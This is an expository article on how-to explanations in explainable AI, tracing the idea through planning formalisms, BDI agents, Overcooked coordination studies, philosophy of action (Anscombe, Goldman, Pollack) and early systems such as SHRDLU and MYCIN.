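# How-to explanations of agents: the actions and believed transitions by which an agent would achieve a desire

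## Agents, desires, beliefs and plans

A how-to explanation answers the question "How would you achieve this?" It lists the actions an agent would take and the changes the agent expects them to cause, up to the point where it has what it wanted. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them, such as a program playing a game, a robot clearing a table or a person cooking dinner. How-to explanations belong to explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The field takes its vocabulary partly from the mathematics of planning and learning and partly from the way people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour.

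Suppose a visitor to a kitchen sees a chef fill a pot with water and asks him why. "Because the hob was unused" would be true but unhelpful, whereas "To cook pasta" would tell the visitor what the water is for. If the visitor then asked how, the chef could say that he will put the pot on the hob and turn the hob on. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Policy Graphs and Intention* to criticise their own field. They point out that most methods for explaining software relate an output to some feature of the input, like the chef's first answer, but people usually want to know the purpose of an action. A telic (or teleological) explanation gives that purpose, and a how-to explanation describes how the agent would achieve it.

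### States, actions and policies

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. For the chef, it might be a short list of facts: the pot is empty, the chef is holding it, and the hob is free. An action is something the agent can do, and a transition is the change from one state to the next after an action. Filling the pot replaces "the pot is empty" with "the pot is full of water" and leaves "the hob is free" unchanged. The list omits nearly everything about the kitchen. Somebody has to decide which facts belong on it, and an explanation based on the list can include only those facts.

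An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions, and it may be random. The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) sets out. It has a set of states S and a set of actions A. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state, not on the history that led to it.

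The two functions together give the probability of any course of events. Suppose a chef with a full pot moves it to the hob nine times in ten, and 95 of every 100 such moves end without a spill. The probability of both the action and the result is then 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Each further step in a sequence adds two more factors to the product, one for the action and one for its result.

Real agents rarely see the whole state of their environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the general case, in which an agent receives an observation from the environment, uses it to update its internal state, and follows a policy that selects actions based on that internal state. The Markov decision process is a simplification in which the observation reveals everything relevant. Without that simplification, the situation as the agent represents it can differ from the actual situation.

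### Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans

An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true of the world. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) notes that they may be incomplete or inaccurate. Some beliefs are about what actions do. A believed transition is the change that an agent, or a model standing in for it, predicts an action will cause. A chef who turns a stove knob expecting a flame has a believed transition even if the gas is off.

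A desire is a situation or act that would count as success for the agent, whether or not the agent is acting on it. Desires can conflict. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe an air-traffic system instructed to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and get as many aircraft as possible through the runway. It may be impossible to do all three. An intention is a desire the agent has committed to pursuing. Unlike desires, an agent's intentions must be consistent with one another. A plan is a set of steps for fulfilling a desire.

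A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in separate data structures. Rao and Georgeff trace this design to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. On each pass through its main loop, the program reads a queue of events, generates options, adds some of them to its intentions, carries out an action if one is due, takes in new events, and drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve. The options come from a library of plans, which programmers usually write in advance. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) defines such a plan as a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a body of steps, each of which is either an action or a further plan. A plan for boiling water might have an order for pasta as its trigger, a free hob as its condition, and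 filling a pot, placing it on the hob and lighting the hob as its body.

Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent should store its intentions rather than work out the best action afresh at every moment, because the world can change while it calculates. Recalculating after every change wastes time, and carrying out a course of action regardless of changes risks failure, so the agent records what it has chosen and reconsiders only on certain occasions. Their example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Once its sequencing agent has chosen a landing order, it keeps to that order until all the aircraft have landed or it no longer believes that the next one can meet its slot. A change in the wind alone does not make it reconsider. Storing the course of action also helps someone who wants an explanation, because a program can print it from memory.

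Reinforcement learning gives no such assurance. The designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward. The resulting policy is often a neural network, a large array of numbers that turns a description of the state into a choice of action. It may reliably make an agent boil water before adding pasta without containing a list of steps or anything that represents pasta as a goal. Some reinforcement learning systems do plan, although the method itself does not require it. Murphy's survey covers several that search through possible futures before they act, including the board-game program AlphaZero.

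In a typical agent built on a language model, a program describes the task and the situation in text, the model writes a reply, and the program carries out the action named in the reply. Agiollo and Omicini observe that this textual description serves roughly the same purpose as a BDI agent's beliefs. They also report, with disapproval, that builders increasingly treat notions like belief and intention as unnecessary and leave them out of the design. A language model can write out a plan when asked, but its next action may depart from that plan unless the surrounding program enforces it.

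The explainer of an opaque agent cannot inspect or cannot read its inner workings, so an observer has to supply the mental terms used to describe it. In the method of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, a desire is an observer's guess about what the agent is after, and the strength of the corresponding intention is the probability, estimated from watching the agent, that it will fulfil that desire. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead relates intention to causality, and uses its definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concede that attributing intentions to an agent that has no explicit ones may be strictly wrong. They defend the practice on the grounds that people explain one another this way all the time, and that one can check how often the attributions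 come true.

### The Overcooked kitchen

The checking is easiest in a small world with known rules. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built one from the video game *Overcooked* to study how well AI agents cooperate with people. Two players each control a chef in a kitchen of square tiles, and the only objects are onions, dishes and soup. A chef has six possible actions: moving up, down, left or right, staying put, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front. When interacting, the chef picks up an onion if he is facing an onion dispenser, drops the onion in if he is facing a pot, and puts down whatever he is carrying if he is facing an empty counter.

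When a pot holds three onions, the soup cooks for 20 time steps. A chef with a dish can then scoop out the soup and carry it to the serving tile. Each delivery earns both players a reward of 20. Earlier steps earn no reward, so putting an onion in a pot benefits an agent only if a soup is eventually delivered. Human players play the same game with arrow keys and a space bar. The instructions reproduced in *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to unfamiliar partners, are to serve as many orders as possible before the level ends.

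Two chefs cannot stand on the same tile, so they easily block each other in the layout that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call Simple, a cramped room with a single pot. In their Random 0 layout, the chefs are confined to separate parts of the kitchen, and the one on the left has to pass onions and dishes over the counter to the one on the right.

The partner also makes transitions uncertain, because the next state depends on what both chefs do. A chef who knows every rule can still be wrong about what will follow from a given move. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a kitchen that has one finished soup and one pot still short of onions. It would be best for the human to top up the pot while the program delivers the soup, but the human is about to pick up a plate and deliver the soup himself. A program that expects its partner to play optimally is wrong only in its believed transitions,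 but it carries on towards the dishes and the two fail to coordinate.

### What makes an answer good

An explanation answers somebody's question, so it can be judged like a turn in a conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of cooperative conversation and grouped its rules, or maxims, under four headings. Speakers should say what is true and what they have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner). *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, credits the psychologist Denis Hilton with the argument that explanations are themselves conversations and should follow the same maxims. The chef's remark about the hob was true, short and clear, but it wasn't relevant.

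The relevance of an explanation depends on what the questioner already knows, as a survey by Wang and colleagues shows. They asked 33 volunteers from academic institutions to imagine a household robot that does something unexpected. In one scenario, the user tells the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher, and it opens the dishwasher first even though it is closer to the table. Participants rated the usefulness of six possible explanations for each action from 1 to 5. Naming the robot's overall goal scored 1.59 on average, hardly better than naming the action itself (1.53). Stating the particular conditions behind the robot's choice scored 4.38.

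This seems to contradict the chef example, in which the visitor wanted to know the goal. But the user in the dishwasher scenario set the goal and hardly needs to hear it again, and probably lacks some other fact, such as that the robot cannot open the door with its hands full. Extra detail also lowered the score, to 4.06 when the answer included a redundant action and to 3.88 when it recited the robot's beliefs at length. The sample was small, and the participants judged written scenarios without having to use the explanations, so the figures measure what people like to hear more than what they understand.

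The maxims can also conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out. A speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without enough evidence. With software, the sharpest conflict is between truth and clarity. The preprint *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) remarks that the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the most interpretable, meaning the easiest to follow, might be a simplified and possibly misleading story. Reliability depends only on the source of the explanation, whereas interpretability depends on who receives it, so the same answer can be clear to an engineer and useless to a customer.

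How much accuracy an explanation should give up for clarity depends on its purpose. Someone looking for a fault in an agent needs detail that would distract someone working alongside it. In Overcooked, an answer that listed every keypress and everything the partner might do would be accurate but nearly unreadable. "I will fetch a dish, scoop out the soup and serve it" is easy to follow, but it is false whenever the other chef gets to the pot first.

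## What a how-to explanation says

The answer "I will fetch a dish, scoop out the soup and serve it" lists three actions but not what each one changes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the full answer as a "sequence of actions and believed transitions". An exact definition must also specify where the sequence starts and stops.

### The parts of an answer

The desire determines where the explanation stops. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) write a desire d as a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a set of states in which certain facts hold and a_d is the action that counts as success in those states. For the desire to serve soup, S_d contains every state in which the chef holds soup and faces the serving tile, and a_d is "interact". The starting state, s₀, matters because a chef already holding a dish has less to do.

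The explanation itself is a list of pairs (a₁, Δ₁), (a₂, Δ₂), …, (aₙ, Δₙ). Each aᵢ is an action and each Δᵢ is the change the agent expects to follow it. A change has two parts: the facts that will become true, Δᵢ⁺, and the facts that will stop being true, Δᵢ⁻. Applying the changes in order gives the states the agent expects to pass through:

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ − Δᵢ⁻) ∪ Δᵢ⁺

The list is complete when its last action is a_d and the state just before that action belongs to S_d.

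In the cramped Overcooked kitchen, for example, a program that learned to work with an imitation of a human player is holding a dish and facing a pot of finished soup. Its answer to "How will you service?" (meaning "serve the soup") has four steps. After "interact", the chef holds soup instead of a dish and the pot is empty. After "right", the chef has to go down to reach the serving tile. After "down", the serving tile is within reach, and a second "interact" delivers the soup. The answer includes only the facts that change, because they would be hard to find in a full description of the kitchen at every step.

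In the third step, the pot also goes from empty to partly filled. A chef carrying soup cannot put an onion in a pot, so this change must be the partner's work. It still belongs in the list because Δ covers everything the agent expects to be different after the action, whoever causes it.

Some desires fit the definition less well. In their 2024 preprint, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that an agent may want to reach a state, stay in one, perform an action in one, or make a particular transition, such as crossing a finish line. If the agent only wants to reach a state, a_d is omitted and the list ends on arrival, but if it wants to stay in a state, the list has no such end. Their example is Cartpole, a standard exercise in which a program moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. They would expect the program to answer that the pole is leaning left, so it will move left, after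 which the pole will no longer be leaning. That fully explains how the program will straighten the pole, but covers only the first moment of keeping it upright. A complete answer to how it will keep the pole upright would be a rule for every possible lean.

### "Why?" goes up and "how?" goes down

The definition does not specify the size of a step. "Serve the soup" could be a single action or the last of a hundred keypresses, and both descriptions can be true of the same behaviour.

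In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) explained how such descriptions are related with the example of a man pumping water. He is moving his arm up and down, operating a pump, replenishing a house's water supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can reply that he is operating the pump. If asked why again and again, he will mention the water supply and then the poisoning. Anscombe calls the order of these four descriptions the A–D order. Each description after the first gives an intention with which the man does what the previous one describes, and the last gives an intention of everything before it.

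*The Representation of Action* (Ford, 2017) credits Anscombe with observing that the same series, read backwards, answers "how?". The man is poisoning the household by replenishing its water supply, which he does by operating the pump, which he does by moving his arm. Anscombe identifies this order with what Aristotle called practical reasoning, which starts from something a person wants and leads to an action. The reasoning describes an order among the things he is doing, and she adds that writing it out in full would be absurd as a report of what goes through someone's mind. A how-to explanation can likewise get the order of an agent's steps right even if the agent never recited them to itself.

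The upward and downward series don't always match. Anscombe imagines that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. If he is sincere, the upward series of "why?" answers stops at replenishing the water supply, because he isn't pumping in order to poison the household. The downward series still starts from the poisoning, since pumping is how he is doing it. A how-to explanation can therefore concern a desire the agent isn't pursuing. In that case, there may be no "why?" answers to reverse, and someone has to work out the steps.

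In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studied the relation that the word "by" expresses. In his terms, one act generates another if the agent does the second by doing the first. The connection can be a physical effect, as when a person turns on a light by flipping a switch. It can also be a convention, as when a person bids at an auction by raising a hand, or the circumstances, as when an athlete breaks a record by jumping two metres.

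Generation is different from causation between acts. Flipping the switch causes the light to go on, but, as *Act individuation and basic acts* points out, it doesn't cause the person's act of turning on the light. Anscombe thought that flipping the switch and turning on the light were one act with two descriptions, and Goldman thought they were two acts. A how-to explanation doesn't depend on which view is right, but it does rely on two features of "by" that Goldman identified. The relation is transitive, so the man can truthfully skip the middle levels and say that he is poisoning the household by moving his arm. It is also asymmetric, so he isn't moving his arm by poisoning the household.

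Most lists of steps also need another relation, enablement. In *A Model of Plan Inference*, Martha Pollack (1986) describes a program that answers questions about computer mail, and she distinguishes enablement from generation. Typing the delete command generates deleting the current message, because the user need do nothing more. Typing the command that makes message 15 the current message only enables deleting it, because the user must still type the delete command.

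The man at the pump does everything at once, so his answers to "how?" contain only generation. In the Overcooked answer, moving right and down enables the delivery, and the final "interact" generates it. The first "interact" was the same action, but it generated scooping out the soup. Readers cannot tell the two apart by the action's name, which is one reason for stating the believed transitions.

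The downward series has to end, and for a program it naturally ends at the actions available to it. There are six of these in Overcooked. A person explaining something to someone else can stop sooner, at any step the listener already knows how to carry out.

Ford argues that "why?" is a question for someone observing an action, while "how?" is a question for the agent, who has to find a way of doing it, and that the agent's standpoint comes first. He also denies that an answer to "how?" explains the action it is about, because it gives a way of doing the action but no reason for doing it. If he is right, "how-to explanation" is a misnomer. He is right about the action at the top of the series, since "by pumping" gives no reason for poisoning anyone. But the answer does explain the steps lower down. An observer who has heard how the man would poison the household will understand the arm movements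 as soon as they begin.

### Five questions that use the word "how"

Much of the confusion about how-to explanations comes from the word "how", which introduces several different questions. Suppose a program playing Overcooked has just delivered a soup.

The question "How would you serve another one?" calls for a how-to explanation. The answer describes actions the agent has not taken and may never take, and the results it believes they would have.

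**How did you serve that one?** The answer is a history, and the evidence for it is a record of the game. Suppose the chef set off for the dish dispenser and on the way found a dish that its partner had left on the counter. The history should include finding that dish, which a how-to explanation given beforehand would have left out. When everything goes as expected, the history matches the how-to explanation, so an agent can describe its usual routine in the past tense and pass it off as a history.

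**How can I get a soup?** Here the questioner wants to know what she should do. This is the usual meaning of "how to" in research on intelligible software and on how people can reverse an automated decision. For example, someone who has been refused a loan wants to know which changes to her finances would make the bank's program approve it. The answer has the same form as before, with actions, expected changes and a desire at the end, but the user is now the agent and the program is part of her environment. Experiments that give software users "how to" answers concern this question, so their results may not carry over to answers about a program's own plans.

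The two questions do arise together in Pollack's work. One of her users wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. Before the program can give him a helpful how-to explanation, it has to infer his plan, which is to keep Tom out by setting the permissions. The inferred plan is in effect a how-to explanation of the user.

The question **"How do you work?"** is about an agent's mechanism. The answer might be that a neural network computes a score for each of the six actions and the program picks the highest, which would be true whatever desire the program had. A how-to explanation depends on the desire and the starting state, and it could remain correct if an engineer replaced the network with hand-written rules that chose the same steps. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), an earlier position paper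 from the group behind policy graphs, argues that explanations should communicate an agent's reasons, including its intentions, and not just how it operates.

People ask "How did you manage it?" when a success surprises them. "The partner got out of the way" may be a good answer, although it mentions none of the chef's actions.

### Reasons, causal histories and enabling factors

In a psychological theory associated with Bertram Malle, the surprised question is answered by an enabling factor explanation, which gives what allowed the act to succeed. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson contrast this theory with traditional attribution theory, which sorted explanations of behaviour by whether they placed the cause in the person or in the situation. Malle's theory distinguishes several modes of explanation, three of which apply to intentional acts.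 Besides enabling factor explanations, these are reason explanations, which give the beliefs and desires in light of which the agent acted, and causal history explanations, which give whatever led the agent to have those reasons.

Knobe and Malle illustrate the first two with Jessie, who punishes her son. The broken window can be her reason, because she might have thought, "My son broke the window; therefore I should punish him", but she would not have thought, "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son." Her tyrannical personality may well have led to the punishment, but only as part of the causal history of her reasons. If the punishment was a fine, an enabling factor might be her control of his pocket money.

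Reason explanations are by far the most common. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, citing Malle's work, say they make up three in four explanations of intentional behaviour. They also suggest that a causal history for a reinforcement learning agent would include the reward that shaped its policy, and that one for a BDI agent would include the designer's choice of desires.

One Barcelona group has classified how-to explanations differently in two papers. Its 2024 preprint classes "How do you plan to fulfil it?" as a question about reasons. An agent has an intention only if it has a desire and believes it can fulfil that desire. Naming the desire doesn't explain that belief, but the how-to answer does. The group's 2025 paper instead says the question can be viewed as one about enabling factors, because the answer makes explicit the agent's beliefs about a course of action that would fulfil the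 desire.

The earlier classification fits better. An enabling factor explains a success, so it requires that the agent succeeded, and the agent may not have known about it. A how-to explanation consists of expectations, which can be false. Suppose a chef turns a stove knob when the gas is off. "I will turn the knob, and the burner will light" gives his reason for turning it, but nothing enabled him to light the burner, because it didn't light. Similarly, in an example from *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness*, an agent says that it moved up because it wanted a sponge. When questioned further, it adds that it believes the sponges are up there. That belief was already part of its reason, and the agent left it out only for brevity.

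The later view still has some merit. In a policy graph, the "beliefs" about transitions are frequencies that an observer has counted, so they record how the kitchen actually responded. Someone who doubts that anyone could deliver soup in such a cramped room could read the list of steps as an account of what makes it possible, though they would be using the list to answer a different question.

The preprint's own candidate for enabling factors is a question about when an agent forms an intention, such as whether it commits to delivering soup once the pot is finished. This seems misplaced too, since the answer would explain the agent's commitment, not its success. If the agent isn't pursuing the desire, none of Malle's three categories applies, because they are for explanations of things people have done and the agent hasn't done anything yet.

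### Three tests of an answer

A how-to explanation can be wrong about what the agent believes, how the world would respond, or what the agent would do, and each kind of error needs its own test.

An answer passes the **belief test** if the transitions the agent believes in lead from the state it believes it is in to what it desires. Pollack builds this condition into her account of having a plan. In her example, she believes that Kathy is in hospital, and plans to find out how Kathy is by looking up the hospital's number, calling it, asking for Kathy's room and saying "How are you doing?" Kathy has already gone home, so the steps won't work, but Pollack still has a plan because she believes they will. Anscombe makes the related point about intention that a person cannot be doing one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that it won't bring it about.

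The **world test** starts from the actual state and uses the actual transitions. It does not matter what anyone expects.

The agent passes the **conduct test** if, when pursuing the desire in any of the listed states, it would choose the next action on the list.

In a Markov decision process, the world test concerns the transition probabilities and the conduct test concerns the policy. The probability of a whole sequence combines the two, so a low value doesn't show whether the transitions, the policy or both are responsible. For example, a probability of 0.5 could describe a chef who always heads for the serving tile but gets there only half the time because his partner blocks him, or a chef with a clear path who changes his mind half the time. The first chef needs a better partner or route, while the second needs more training.

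### A locked door

A chef needs flour from the storeroom and doesn't know that the door is locked. He says he will walk to the storeroom, open the door and take the flour. His answer passes the belief test but fails the world test. It also passes the conduct test, because he will walk there and try the handle, and he would take the flour if the door opened. The conduct test is applied to each state separately so that an answer like his can pass if it describes the agent's choices correctly, even though the whole sequence will never happen.

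An observer who knows about the lock could give a better plan that starts with fetching the key. That plan passes the world test but fails the other two, because the chef sees no need for a key and won't fetch one. Which plan is more useful depends on the purpose. The observer should use the chef's false plan to predict where he will be in a minute, but she should tell him about the key if she wants to help him get the flour.

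According to Pollack, earlier programs for inferring plans could not make this distinction because they assumed that the observer and the agent had the same beliefs about actions. Her program keeps the two sets of beliefs separate, so it can distinguish two ways a plan can fail. In the first, a step is impossible, like opening the locked door. In her mail example, the system may have no "faculty-read only" setting. In the second, every step is possible, but the steps don't have the result the agent expects. The user can restrict the file to faculty, but if Tom is the system manager, the restriction doesn't apply to him. A good reply in this case gives the command and adds that it won't keep Tom out.

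Pollack counts eight combinations of whether the requested act is possible, whether the goal is possible and whether the act would achieve the goal. Only one is contradictory, because a goal can't be impossible if a possible act would achieve it. The other seven can all occur, and they need different replies.

She separates all of these from questions that make no sense to the listener. If someone says he wants to talk to Kathy and therefore needs to know how to stand on his head, the natural reply is "Huh?", because the listener can't think of a belief that would connect the two. If he says he needs the hospital's telephone number, the listener can think of one, even if she knows it is false. Similarly, an observer of an opaque agent has a record of its behaviour but no how-to explanation until she can suggest believed transitions that would link the agent's actions to a desire.

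### A good plan that the agent doesn't follow

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues watched two programs that had trained together in the cramped kitchen. One only ever cooked, and the other only ever served. The cook had the same six actions as its partner, so it too could have served soup by fetching a dish, scooping out the soup and delivering it. This sequence explains how the cook could serve soup, but nothing in the cook's behaviour supports it as an explanation of how the cook would do so.

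The conduct test may apply only to an agent that is pursuing the desire. The cook might take exactly these steps if it wanted to serve, but observation can't settle whether it would. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, their method can't reason about a course of action they never observed. A how-to explanation for a desire the agent has never pursued therefore needs other support, such as access to the agent's plans or an experiment that gives it a reason to pursue the desire.

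The four-step answer about serving soup is a less extreme case. From that starting state, the program serves only 50.5% of the time. Otherwise it gives up and leaves the delivery to its partner, which is standing near the dishes and may be about to take one. If giving up means the program has dropped the desire, the answer can still correctly describe how it serves when it does, but a listener who took it as a prediction that the program would serve would be wrong about half the time.

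When an agent's behaviour doesn't match an explanation, the error may be in either one. Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with a list made by a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his own list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. A plan that a BDI agent stores and acts on is like the shopping list, so a departure from it may be a fault in the agent. A plan that an observer has inferred is like the detective's list, so a departure from it counts against the explanation.

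An agent's own account can also be like the detective's. As Ford remarks, a person explaining her action portrays herself as thinking in a certain way, and this portrayal can be false. She might describe a plan that would work, and that she believes would work, when a different calculation led her to act.

### A needless step

Suppose a chef always wipes the counter before he boils water, even when it is clean. Asked how he would boil water, he says he would wipe the counter, fill the pot, put it on the hob and turn on the heat. He believes these steps lead to boiling water, they would in fact do so, and he would take every one of them. His answer therefore passes all three tests, even though wiping the counter is not part of how he boils water.

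Pollack's definition of a plan rules this out. The agent must believe that he can carry out the acts and that together they will achieve the goal, and he must intend to do them for that purpose. He must also believe that each act plays a role in the plan and intend it to play that role. An act plays a role if it generates or enables another act in the plan. Wiping the counter does neither. If the chef believed that water would not boil in an untidy kitchen, wiping the counter would have a role in his plan, and the explanation should include both the wiping and the false belief.

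This condition can't be replaced with the simpler check of deleting a step and seeing whether the remaining steps still reach the goal. That check works for the counter but fails for backups. Suppose a chef who has to wake at five sets two alarm clocks. Either one can be deleted and the other can still wake him, so both count as needless under the check, yet he would oversleep if he deleted both. If each clock fails one time in ten, independently, one clock wakes him 90% of the time and two wake him 99% of the time. The second clock has a role because it makes success more likely, but the check misses this because it only tests whether the remaining steps can succeed.

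### A plan that branches on chance

Sometimes no single list is a good answer. Suppose a chef needs a dish. He can either wait for his partner to pass him one, which works 60% of the time, or search four cupboards in turn, which always works because exactly one of them contains a dish. The dish is equally likely to be in any of the four.

Waiting fits the definition easily, since the chef waits and then has a dish. Searching is harder to fit, because a list that ends with the chef holding a dish must specify the cupboard where he finds it. Any such list has only a 25% chance of being right, even though the search as a whole cannot fail. An explainer who chose the most probable successful list would therefore report that the chef should wait, although searching is the better plan.

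A better answer is "I will open the cupboards in order until I find a dish." This rule makes the next action depend on what the chef sees, so it can be written as a tree with a branch for each result. The three tests apply to the whole tree. The chef has to believe that all the branches, or at least enough of them, lead to a dish. The world test becomes a matter of degree, where searching scores 1 and waiting scores 0.6. The conduct test has to cover branches that may never occur, including what the chef would do after finding the first three cupboards empty.

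Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues offer two ways for an explanation to handle chance. It can give a single optimistic path, on which the agent and the world both behave as well as possible, or a set of randomly sampled paths, some of which end in failure. The samples would show a listener that the chef may search anywhere from one to four cupboards, but she would have to work out for herself that the chef moves on to the next cupboard after finding one empty.

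## Reading the answer from a plan the agent already has

An agent that stores its goals and plans can answer a how-to question by looking up the answer. If the agent has no readable plan, an observer has to infer the answer from its behaviour. Looking it up still takes some work, because a stored plan may not record what each step is for and nearly always contains more than the listener wants to hear.

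### SHRDLU and MYCIN

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU controlled a simulated robot that moved toy blocks around a table, and it discussed its actions with the user in typed English. The program carried out a command by setting up goals and subgoals, and it kept selected parts of the resulting tree (Winograd, 1971, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*). In Winograd's sample dialogue, the robot has moved a green pyramid out of the way while building a stack of three blocks. When the user asks why it picked up the pyramid, SHRDLU replies, "To get rid of it." It answers each further "why?" with the next higher goal: to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, and to build the stack. Its final answer is "Because you asked me to." When the user then asks how it built the stack, SHRDLU answers that it put a large red block on the table, a large green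 cube on the block and the red cube on the green one, letting go of each in turn.

The program answers both "why?" and "how?" from the same tree. To answer "why?", it finds the goal that called for the action and describes it. If there is no higher goal, the action must have been a command. To answer "how?", it lists the subgoals directly below the action, each introduced by "by" or "then". An action at the bottom of the tree has no subgoals, so the program replies "I can't analyze how."

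The answer to "how?" leaves out the pyramid because getting rid of it was three levels below building the stack, and SHRDLU lists only one level at a time. The answer also gives actions without the changes they cause, and it describes how the robot built one stack, not how it would build another. Winograd wanted a later version to answer "How do you build stacks?" by reading its own code and replying that it first finds a space, then chooses blocks, and so on. That would have been much closer to a how-to explanation, but he didn't build it.

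MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections, started from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It worked backwards through if-then rules, asking the physician for any facts it needed. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a RULE command that displayed the rule behind the program's current question, at first in the programming language LISP and later in English. Randall Davis turned this into WHY, which a user could repeat to move up the chain of reasoning to the top goal, and added HOW, which went down the other branches of the reasoning.

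In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays the relevant rule, with three conditions already established and one still open. The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN replies that the category will help identify the organism. He then types HOW followed by the number of an established condition, and MYCIN names the rule that supported it. When he asks about another condition in the same way, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question he had answered.

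A user could also ask how MYCIN would achieve a goal it had not yet reached. The answer is a how-to explanation in which the desire is to know something and the steps are inferences and questions. MYCIN could not explain why its rules held because, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, it had no record of the mechanisms that connected a rule's conditions to its conclusion. This mattered most for students, who needed more than a reminder of rules they already knew.

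### Preconditions, effects and causal links

SHRDLU and MYCIN could explain what a step was for because they had reached it from a higher goal. Many planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, return only a flat list of steps, so the purpose of each step has to be inferred from the descriptions of the actions.

Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, set out the usual form of these descriptions. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. A plan is a solution if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. In Overcooked, a chef with empty hands and a pot of finished soup could serve it in three steps:

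| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a dish | hands empty | holding dish | hands empty |
| Scoop out the soup | holding dish, soup ready | holding soup | holding dish, soup ready |
| Serve | holding soup | soup served, hands empty | holding soup |

The last two columns are the Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ of a how-to explanation, so the planner already has the actions and the believed transitions, but not yet the connections between them.

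A causal link (A, e, B) records that action A produces a fact e, that a later action B needs e, and that nothing between them makes e false. To find the links, a program takes each fact in the goal and each precondition in the plan and searches backwards for the nearest earlier action that produced it. Here the goal is "soup served", which serving produces. Serving needs "holding soup", which comes from scooping. Scooping needs "holding dish", which comes from fetching, and "soup ready", which no action produces because it was true at the start. Fetching needs "hands empty", which was also true at the start. The plan therefore has five links:

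- (Start, hands empty, Fetch)
- (Start, soup ready, Scoop)
- (Fetch, holding dish, Scoop)
- (Scoop, holding soup, Serve)
- (Serve, soup served, Goal)

A link between two actions in the plan records what Pollack calls enablement. Following the links forwards from an action shows what the action is for. For example, the chef fetches a dish so that he can scoop out the soup, and he scoops it out so that he can serve it. Following the links backwards from the goal gives the steps of the how-to explanation.

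The links also help decide what to leave out. The chef's hands are empty again after he serves, but no later step depends on this, so the answer can omit it. If the plan had begun with wiping the counter, no link would have led from that step to anything else, which would show that it was unnecessary. Links can also show where a plan is fragile. The fact "soup ready" has to stay true from the start until the chef comes back with a dish, and his partner could scoop out the soup in the meantime.

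### Steps that make other steps necessary

A causal link is usually worded as "the robot does A to achieve e, which enables B." Lindner and Olz found that this wording can produce nonsense. In their example, a robot has to serve a coke from the fridge and always keep coke in the fridge. The fridge has room for only one coke, so it must be empty before the robot can refill it. Serving the coke empties the fridge, so a causal link connects serving to refilling. The explanation is then "the robot serves the coke to empty the fridge, which enables it to refill the fridge."

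If the program shortens the explanation by skipping the middle of the chain, it gives a worse explanation, that serving the coke achieves there being coke in the fridge. A rule that favours links leading straight to the goal would work here, because "coke served" is itself a goal, but it would fail if the robot's goal were to be paid for the coke. Serving would then have one link to getting paid and one to refilling, and neither would lead straight to a goal.

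Sometimes the causal link is missing. A robot passes too close to someone and then apologises, because its goals include making up for every breach of manners. A robot can apologise even when it has done nothing wrong, so the apology has no precondition and no causal link connects it to the close pass. But "I said sorry because I passed too close" is still the right explanation.

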